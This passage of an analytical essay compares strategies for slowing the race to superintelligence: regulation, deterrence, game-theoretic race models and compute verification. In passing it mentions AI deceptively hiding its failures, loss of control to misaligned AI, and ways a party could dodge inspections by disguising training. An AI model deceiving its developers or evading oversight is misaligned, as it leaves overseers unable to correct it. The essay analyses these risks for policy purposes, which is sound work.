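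Kokotajlo says that Plans B, C and D could each be either a first choice or a backup if talks fail. In the team's short stories about these plans, the talks fail each time because the United States won't let China check American compliance, so the lack of an agreement is partly an American choice.

Under Plan D, companies automate their own research as fast as they can and help the government put AI in charge of weapons and factories. This race requires less cooperation than any other option on the list, but it works only if the losing side accepts defeat without attacking and alignment is easy enough to solve at full speed.

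The AI Futures Project expects such a race to end with people losing control of AI or with a few people holding enormous power. Its best guess is that the heads of the leading companies understand this and keep racing because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals.

Plan C relies on the kind of careful company described in Karnofsky's playbook. That company would need a lead large enough to allow a pause, and at least three American companies have recently taken turns having the best model. A leader that paused for five weeks, the difference between Plans D and C in Lifland's estimates, might lose its lead. The AI Futures Project itself does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily.

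The companies could try to slow down together. If they all trusted the same outside experts to measure the risk each was taking, they could reduce that risk in small steps, with each company continuing only as long as the others did. The AI Futures Project thinks this might work without a government but calls the arrangement very fragile, since one company could restart the race by defecting.

Karnofsky and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much a few months would help. Karnofsky thought a lead of several months could allow huge amounts of automated alignment research. Kokotajlo finds three months absurdly short for learning to build a mind smarter than its makers that shares their values. He expects developers to change their methods more than once on the way to superintelligence, and to have to stop and redo some training. They also can't learn from failures that a deceptive AI hides.

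AI researchers would help, and Kokotajlo thinks a billion honest ones, thinking at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. Even that would take years, and it assumes that someone has already made the AI researchers honest. Karnofsky's view depends on that step being easy. A few months may be plenty if it is, but otherwise the leader will use up its lead getting advice from systems it can't trust.

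### Regulation at home

A government can make all of its AI companies slow down at once, as Plan C+ proposes, so that none has to fear being overtaken by the others. The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways to do this, and thinks the American government could start immediately with little preparation.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none to train new models. They would still earn money, and people could keep using the AI they already had.

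A longer-lasting rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research. They could use the remaining 5% to make AI more capable. Kokotajlo guesses that companies now use about half of their compute for research and training, so this would be a drastic cut.

Regulators can't easily tell safety research from other research, and much research is both. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that secretly used the share to improve its models would then pay for all of the work, and its competitors would get the results. But a company might keep its best methods out of the safety work to stop them leaking, which would make the research less relevant to its real systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the results were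 good.

The third option would allow companies to use an AI model in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would often get a new model before the company's researchers could use it. People who hope for a smooth transition have most reason to fear the opposite order. The rule would slow research a lot if AI research sped up enormously, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind, but it would slow research only a little if progress stayed gradual. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen therefore have less reason to oppose it.

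The authors would most like to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government might forbid any company to run more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward companies for using safer designs as well as for going slowly. The limit is still very permissive. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. They acknowledge that their limit is much looser than this, but think even it might be very hard to meet during an intelligence explosion.

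Plan C+ needs no promise from China, but it works only while China stays behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and copy American methods. Kokotajlo even says that the best way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI. MIRI estimated six months, and the time is short on either estimate. If China ignored the American example, the United States would have to speed up again or accept being overtaken.

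The regulators could also fail. Most of the delay from a fixed limit on research compute would come early, while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety work. Direct limits on risk avoid this problem, but they depend on assessors' opinions. Companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute are cruder but harder to abuse, because they are the same for everyone.

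Opponents of regulation often say that it would let China win the AI race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates were asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, at a time when America had about ten times as much compute as China. That is a good answer for modest rules such as testing and disclosure, but not for a rule that left companies 5% of their compute for improving their models.

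The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes 23 measures that it thinks people with different expectations could all support, starting with public information about how much AI research is automated. It wants policies to focus on serious and irreversible harm, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if AI never automates its own research. They should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that a government is likely to misuse. Plan C+ would have trouble meeting the condition about misuse, and perhaps also the one about disadvantage, since an American slowdown that China didn't match would penalise the more careful country.

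Two of the 23 measures would prepare for cooperation without assuming it will happen. American officials would use their existing talks with China to develop ways to verify compliance with an agreement, and national AI institutes would work together on the same problem. The Institute for Progress notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the means to slow automated AI research internationally.

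Kokotajlo now wishes that *AI 2040* had begun with domestic regulation. He accepts Richard Ngo's criticism that the plan conceded too much to the idea that America can't regulate until China does. Large parts of the American public want strict rules whatever other countries do. Although Kokotajlo is very worried about the race, he admits that his plan took a pessimistic assumption about politics for granted.

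Governments can also change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo observes that the Trump administration went from treating a licensing system for AI as unthinkable to using export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model. One sudden intervention makes it hard to argue that officials would never interfere, though it doesn't show that they could run a careful system of limits for years.

### Sabotage and deterrence

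In Hamamoto's summary of Plan B, the president forms a coalition of countries that may use advanced AI if they follow American rules. The leading American laboratories merge into one project under the president's control. Other countries ask how they can tell whether the United States is following its own rules, and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president's advisers are pressing the president to choose between handing control to AI and escalating towards war.

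A plan for acting alone still needs much cooperation. America's allies have to join, its companies have to give up their independence, and China has to tolerate sabotage without going to war. The American government also has to use the extra time for safety, even though it now controls the leading project and faces an angrier rival. *AI 2040* expresses "complicated feelings" about Plan B. It says that the plan, done well, could buy more time than Plan C, but that the risk of war is high and that leaders could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

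In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a more symmetrical arrangement called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed about to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would disable its AI project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. This threat would deter every state from trying. The three argued that this is already the default, because AI projects are large, vulnerable and hard to hide, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on how far each response could go. They also proposed measures to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and efforts to stay competitive.

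The attraction is that nobody has to trust anybody. Fear of attack could restrain even a government that cares nothing about misalignment.

But the threat works only if each side can tell when the other has crossed the line. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack that is impossible to miss. A country using this kind of AI deterrence would have to strike before its rival succeeded, based on guesses about what was happening inside a data centre. The decisive step might be a better algorithm that looks like routine work from outside. Governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late, but acting sooner risks bombing a data centre over an ordinary training run. Each side also has a reason to hide and harden its facilities, which would make those guesses less reliable.

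Governments could make deterrence much safer by agreeing on what counts as a bid for dominance and letting each other watch for one, but this would require them to negotiate many of the terms of a treaty. The negotiated slowdown in *AI 2040* includes a version of this arrangement, in which each country can destroy the other's new data centres. Deterrence is therefore more convincing as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one.

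### Planning without a mood

Some writers think it is unhelpful to sort these plans into gloomy and hopeful ones. Drexler argues that people who take part should compare options instead of odds, because solving one problem can raise the chance of solving others. Suppose success requires solutions to three problems, and each has a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of solving all three is less than 1%, and planning for that looks foolish. But if the first problem is steering superintelligence, and steerable superintelligence would raise the chance of solving each of the others to 90%, the chance of solving all three is about 16%.

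In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, Drexler uses this reasoning to work backwards from a good outcome. Superintelligent AI could break into any insecure computer, so a good outcome probably requires software that is mathematically proven to be secure, and writing enough of it probably requires AI. Faster technology could set off arms races, so stability requires defences that countries can build faster than weapons. Drexler thinks people neglect such possibilities because any future with several unprecedented successes seems unrealistic, although every good future may contain several.

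This is a good way to find work worth doing early, but a poor way to choose between strategies, because that choice depends on the odds that Drexler sets aside. Someone who gives steerable superintelligence a 90% chance should put effort into preparing for it, while someone who gives it 5% has more reason to try to delay superintelligence. Dai's worry also matters here, since AI may make the other problems worse before it can solve them.

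In early 2026, Nora Ammann, another AI safety researcher, described two ways the transition could fail. The first is domination, in which a misaligned AI or a small group of people gains enough power to impose its will on everybody else. The second is erosion, in which nobody wins but competition puts anyone who spends effort on safety, beauty or human control at a disadvantage, until those things disappear. Measures against one can make the other more likely. A single project strong enough to end the race might also be strong enough to rule the world, while spreading power widely can intensify competition.

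She proposes a middle course, which is to make cooperation easier. Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because it is too hard to find out the facts, work out what people want, settle the terms and check that everyone keeps them. AI could negotiate on behalf of individuals and organisations, and secure chips and tamper-evident sensors could show that they were keeping their promises. Groups that cooperated well could invest in defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Eventually even a powerful AI might gain more by joining them than by attacking.

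Small agreements would make larger ones easier, so this wouldn't require one grand treaty. But Ammann assumes that AI will improve fairly gradually and that nobody will dominate for at least a few years. She says her proposal may not help much in a fast takeoff. The proposal also depends on defence being easier than attack. Kokotajlo thinks well-funded defenders can handle most misuse of AI, except biological weapons, because one terrorist with a good enough pathogen might defeat any number of vaccine makers.

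Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticises both naive pessimism and naive optimism in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some people discussed AI risk in an almost religious way and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence to justify them. By 2026, he thinks, politicians were making the opposite mistake, focusing mainly on AI's opportunities even though the danger was closer. He recommends admitting uncertainty and keeping government intervention as narrow as possible.

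Amodei's strategy resembles Plan C+ with a stronger emphasis on China. He considers stopping AI or slowing it substantially untenable, because other companies would continue, and authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. He would instead deny those countries advanced chips, which might give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic likewise argues that a good transition depends partly on where the most capable systems are built first.

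This strategy has the advantage that a government can start on it alone. However, Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, and its competitors could give the same reason he does for continuing. The chip controls may also make a later agreement harder. Kokotajlo thinks they probably already have, partly because of smuggling. If China's government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips in the country are, it can't prove to the United States that it has no covert project, even if both governments want a deal. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

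## Whether rivals are bound to race

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both argue that if one country or company holds back, its rivals will overtake it. That is a good reason not to hold back alone, but it doesn't show that rivals would refuse to hold back together. Whether they would refuse depends on how much each would gain by going ahead while the others held back, and on how far each trusts the others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate these questions.

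### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks the outcomes for each player from best to worst: defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor questions two robbers separately and offers to free either one who testifies against a silent partner. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if they had stayed silent.

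In an assurance game, each player likes mutual cooperation best. For example, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing, so each prefers to hunt the stag only if he expects the other to do the same.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both defect. The assurance game has two, one good and one bad, and the players could end up in either. A treaty in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, while in an assurance game each side mainly needs good reason to believe that the other is complying.

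People often say "prisoner's dilemma" when they could mean either game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the phrase for labs that would be safer if they all slowed down but are afraid to slow down alone, a situation that occurs in both games.

### A worked example

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to slow down or race. Each gets 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does.

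Now suppose that any race, even with a single racer, has a probability *q* of ending in loss of control, in which case everyone gets 0. One side's expected payoffs become:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5(1 − *q*) | 2(1 − *q*) |

If the rival slows down, racing is better only if 5(1 − *q*) is more than 4, which means *q* is below 0.2. Once *q* is at least 0.2, neither side gains by breaking a mutual slowdown, so restraint is stable. A mutual race is also stable, because 2(1 − *q*) is still more than 0, so the game has changed from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

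A rival's best choice then depends on the probability *p* it assigns to the other slowing down. On average, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 5(1 − *q*)*p* + 2(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), so slowing down is at least as good when *p* is at least 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + 3*q*).

| Chance that a race ends in loss of control (*q*) | Confidence needed to slow down (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | No amount is enough |
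| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | About 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | About 0.19 |

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. The example scores loss of control at 0, no worse than slowing down alone. If that score were −5, restraint would become stable at a risk of 10%. Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which MIRI quotes, would then meet the threshold throughout its range rather than only in the upper part.

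A pessimist who believes that *q* is high therefore has to explain why, if there is good evidence that racing would probably destroy the racers, the rivals won't come to believe it. The evidence may arrive too late, or each company may believe that only its competitors' AI is dangerous. These explanations are reasonable, but they don't follow from competition itself. They are claims about how people form beliefs, and better evidence might change those beliefs.

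Rivals who agree about the danger may still race. At *q* = 0.3, a government that thought its rival had a two-thirds chance of slowing down should still race. An optimist therefore has to explain what would make each government more confident that the other will slow down, whether inspections, a record of kept promises or small steps that each side takes in turn.

Some leaders of AI companies say they would prefer restraint if others joined in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By September, Amodei was publicly advocating a slower pace, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed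 support. Public statements are easy to make, but these at least describe the preferences of players in an assurance game.

### Why a halt and a slowdown create different temptations

In two recent models, whether rivals race depends heavily on what restraint means. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), considers two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. One of them always reaches AGI in the end. The first to do so gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* for the added danger if either accelerates.

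If two rival countries both develop AI at the normal pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone reduces its cautious rival's chance to *x*. Its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* is the value of being first and *B* is the value of being second. If this gain is more than *c*, the loss each country expects from the added danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt. For example, if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and the cautious country keeps a 25% chance of winning, accelerating gains 2. Mutual restraint is then stable if each country's expected loss from the added danger is more than 2.

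*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, models a complete stop instead. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. A side that breaks the halt wins with probability 1 − *q* and causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, breaking the halt is worthwhile only when *q* is below 10%. The post partly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that an agreement could make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

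How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, because a side deciding whether to break a halt compares winning with not racing at all. It affects only how much trust each side needs. In the worked example, suppose the side that slowed down alone got 1 instead of 0 when the race ended safely. Restraint would still become stable at *q* = 0.2, but the confidence needed at *q* = 0.5 would fall from 0.4 to 0.25.

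Under a negotiated slowdown, by contrast, someone still gets there first, so each side keeps worrying about who it will be, and a bigger prize makes cheating more tempting. A halt should therefore be more stable in this respect than a plan like *AI 2040*, unless the winner shares the benefits widely enough to shrink the difference between *A* and *B*. But a halt gives up those benefits. If mutual restraint in the worked example were worth 3 instead of 4, the threshold for *q* would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

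A second version of the RAND model accounts for time. The countries choose again in each round and earn something from ordinary AI until one of them reaches AGI. When AGI is far off, these earnings can keep both countries at the normal pace, provided that pace is the more profitable way to develop ordinary AI. As AGI gets closer, the earnings matter less and the one-off comparison between the prize and the danger matters more. Cooperation then becomes harder for countries that consider the prize larger than the danger, and easier for those that consider the danger larger.

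The prize and the danger may also rise together. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, and that people would be most likely to lose control of it in that case. If so, the arguments for an overwhelming prize are also arguments for a high *q*. Someone who expects a winner-takes-all race but little risk of losing control has to explain why a larger prize would not bring a larger risk.

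### A race in which one team is ahead

In the examples so far, the rivals are equals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how careful a team with a lead can be without losing the race.

In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

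Suppose every team knows all the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and could expect about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

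So the leader can raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, but if it goes any higher, the second team has a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's level is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. For a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The heads of AI companies have enmity in this sense if each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals, even if they don't hate each other. The AI Futures Project thinks they do see themselves this way.

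The formula supports Aschenbrenner's view that a large lead allows more caution. But halving the enmity of the team that is behind helps just as much as doubling the lead. If a country doubled its lead through sabotage but also doubled its rival's enmity, it would have no more room for caution than before. Promising to share the benefits might work better, if the rival believed the promise.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity whose capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 2.

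| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to assume it is as likely to win as any other. With one rival, it has too much to lose by taking risks, but with four, it cuts corners on safety to improve its chances. A team that knows it is weak also has a reason to cut corners, and when every team knows the race is close, the leader has to cut them too.

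Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. If enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can also be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. It is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but this is hardly possible for companies that publish test scores for each new model.

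*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to two states that either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, with none. It also allows a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. If the states are equally matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, then by the paper's formulas a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced.

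A state with a lead of 0.2 will pause, whatever its rival does, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The state behind will keep racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The state behind can therefore be the one that prevents a deal, whereas in *AI 2027* the leading country refuses one.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence on governments comes mainly from 2023 and 2024 and includes Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. The model may also overstate the benefits of restraint, because in the model a pause removes all of the risk.

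### Races in which rivals can respond

The 2013 model's finding that information is dangerous does not necessarily count against inspections. In the model, the information concerns who is ahead, and each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can see another slow down and then do the same.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can respond to each other by changing speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap between AI and safety research widens. The firms care only about profit. If they also cared about harm to other people, restraint would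 be easier to sustain.

When the risk is low, the firms race, and no lasting slowdown is stable if they start level. When the risk is moderate, racing and *pacing* (keeping level with safety research) are both stable. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about on its own. When the risk is high, pacing is still stable but all-out racing is not. In the worked example above, where one side's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger, a mutual race is always stable. Here, a leader that slows down makes the most advanced AI safer, so it can gain from doing so even if its rival doesn't slow down.

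Faster safety research lowers the level of risk at which restraint becomes possible. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative profit figures, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 on their risk scale when safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, and from 0.1 to 0.2 when it moves at 90% of that speed.

In another of their illustrations, a firm with a small lead slows down in the hope that its rival will too. The rival never does, and the leader resumes racing once the rival has caught up. The leader ends up with only about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how much a real company would lose from a failed attempt. But the example shows that trying to start a slowdown need not be ruinous if a firm can go back to racing.

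Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm may learn only months later that a rival has broken an agreement to slow down. If two firms agree to go at half speed and one secretly races for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of risk, firms will keep to such an agreement only if breaches are discovered soon enough.

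*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, models two firms that can never restart once they stop. Each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, both race until disaster is certain. If they have moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster. If they have high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring does not always help these firms. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first, so both may wait. At moderate trust, some improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an agreement that would have worked with less monitoring, although very fast monitoring restores it. The problem arises partly because stopping is permanent. This suggests that rivals should start with small, reversible reductions, so that whoever goes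 first loses less.

### How people behave in a race game

These models predict what rational players would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

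Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback for whoever won or tied. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who did so half the time faced half that chance.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

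The rival's behaviour mattered more. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and this held across the statistical models. Participants who began with unsafe development also tended to continue with it. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest analyses, when both players had just played safely, a player who was ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for players' first choices. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

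People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%, a worrying result for pessimists. But they also tended to show restraint when the other player did, as they would in an assurance game, which is encouraging for optimists. The setback in this experiment affected only the player who suffered it, so the results do not show how people would respond to a catastrophe that harmed both sides. Members of the public playing for small stakes may also behave differently from heads of state.

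AI systems are not a good substitute for human participants here. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same kind of game with two to five players. The models did not share a strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their payoffs, and describing the same game differently could change their choices.

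### What the models leave out

Real races have more than two participants. Suppose that one company in the worked example has four rivals, any one of which could spoil a slowdown by racing. At *q* = 0.5, the company still needs a 40% chance that all of them will slow down. If they decide independently, each must be about 80% likely to do so. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects, on average, to lose by reaching AGI. Mergers could help, though they would also concentrate power.

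Rivals may also disagree about *q*. If one side thinks it is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 0.1, the second will race whatever the first does, since racing alone looks worth 4.5 to it and restraint only 4. The first side, knowing this, should race too. One rival that thinks the danger is low can therefore undo an agreement that everyone else wants, which makes shared evidence about the danger valuable. The possibility of disagreement is also the best reply to the argument that everyone will hold back if *q* is high, because each side has to believe in the danger and also believe that the other does.

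A country's choices also depend on its domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party has to compete in a presidential election every four years, so it may reject a policy that would benefit the country in the long run. A Chinese leader has domestic rivals and interests to satisfy too. But domestic politics can also favour restraint, as it might in the United States, where much of the public wants strict rules on AI.

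Finally, the people who decide may gain more from racing than those they represent. In the worked example, suppose that racing alone is worth 6 to a company's chief executive instead of 5, because winning would bring them money, fame or power. Restraint is then stable only if *q* is at least a third. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggested that an ageing leader might accept a risk to everyone for a chance that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to extend their own life. The post's author doubted that politicians were thinking this way yet, but said that the heads of AI companies "very well might be".

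## Whether an agreement could be checked and would last

Rivals willing to hold back together still need good reason to believe that the other side is doing so. Most proposals for checking this in AI rely on monitoring compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports this approach partly on the grounds that advanced AI needs enormous amounts of compute and that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

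### Finding the chips

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a negotiated slowdown, contains one of the most detailed procedures for checking an agreement. The United States and China begin by declaring how many AI chips they have, where they are and how many more their factories are making. Each side then checks the other's declaration against records of purchases and sales. In Alexander's account for Astral Codex Ten, inspectors trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan. Most chips are hard to hide because they are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces.

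Satellite images offer a way to check compliance without relying on anyone's records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and finds that the announcements did not always match activity at the sites. Such images can expose false claims about known sites but would be less useful for finding underground sites.

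Next, the two governments would take control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or places where one of the two has great influence. The governments would post inspectors in the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. New and existing chips would go to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors could visit.

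Some chips would go untracked. Alexander says the AI Futures Project expects to locate all but 1.5% of existing chips. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that about 1% of useful compute is outside large data centres, including laptops and small companies' servers, which nobody plans to track down. Both figures come from people who support the plan, and smuggling makes them less certain.

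### Telling a running model from one in training

Plan A limits training but lets companies keep serving customers, so inspectors have to determine which of the two a chip is being used for. They can't determine this from the chip's location alone.

One method relies on the fact that training a model requires much more communication between chips than running it for customers. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas a model that is answering customers mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors could remove the fast network that connects racks of chips and limit traffic on the slower one. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion weights. But some newer training methods compress their updates and send them only occasionally, which by one rough estimate could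 reduce the slowdown in training to about a factor of ten.

Inspectors could also wipe the chips' memory regularly to erase any partly trained model. When the engineering company Amodo Design first tested this, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and still missed more than 100 terabytes.

A third method is *recomputation*. A device records everything that enters and leaves a rack, and inspectors rerun a random sample on a separate computer to see whether an approved model produces the same output. The sample can be small. If inspectors rerun 0.1% of the computations, a company that disguises 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that disguises 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. Training a large model would take far more than 5,000 computations, as long as the rules limit the size of each one.

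If the inspectors build the computer that does the rerunning, it might leak the company's secrets, but if the company builds it, the inspectors can't trust the results. A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid this problem by showing cryptographically that a computer ran a program correctly, without revealing private details such as the model's weights. In one set of small experiments, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the computation, although inspectors would again need proofs only for a sample.

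*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers in May 2026 and gives a mixed picture of these methods. Zero-knowledge proofs have become much faster in the past two years. A basic difficulty with recomputation is that the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input, and one team has built a prototype that copes with this. Some chips can already certify which program they are running, but this requires trust in the manufacturer and would probably not be enough against a government that controlled the building where they were kept. Many of the methods are not ready for large-scale use. Most progress has been on proving which model is running, and proving how much compute a company used for training is a newer problem.

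Time is a bigger obstacle than money. According to a summary of the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. But the monitoring devices do not yet exist in a form that governments could install. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on them, thinks they would take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, argues that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides had checked and that could analyse sensitive data without exposing it.

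In *AI 2040*, the world stops training new models for about six months while inspectors set up the monitoring. That is shorter than either estimate, so governments would have to start building the monitoring devices before they had a deal. According to the Oxford report, detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices would also face severe political obstacles. An agreement could therefore cover the training of powerful models much more easily than their military use.

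The Oxford report is especially useful because much of the other work comes from people who want an agreement. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which proposes a monitoring system for existing data centres, was written on behalf of MIRI, which advocates a halt. But advocates are frank about how much work remains. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people and says that efforts to build the field are only beginning.

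### What a hidden project could achieve

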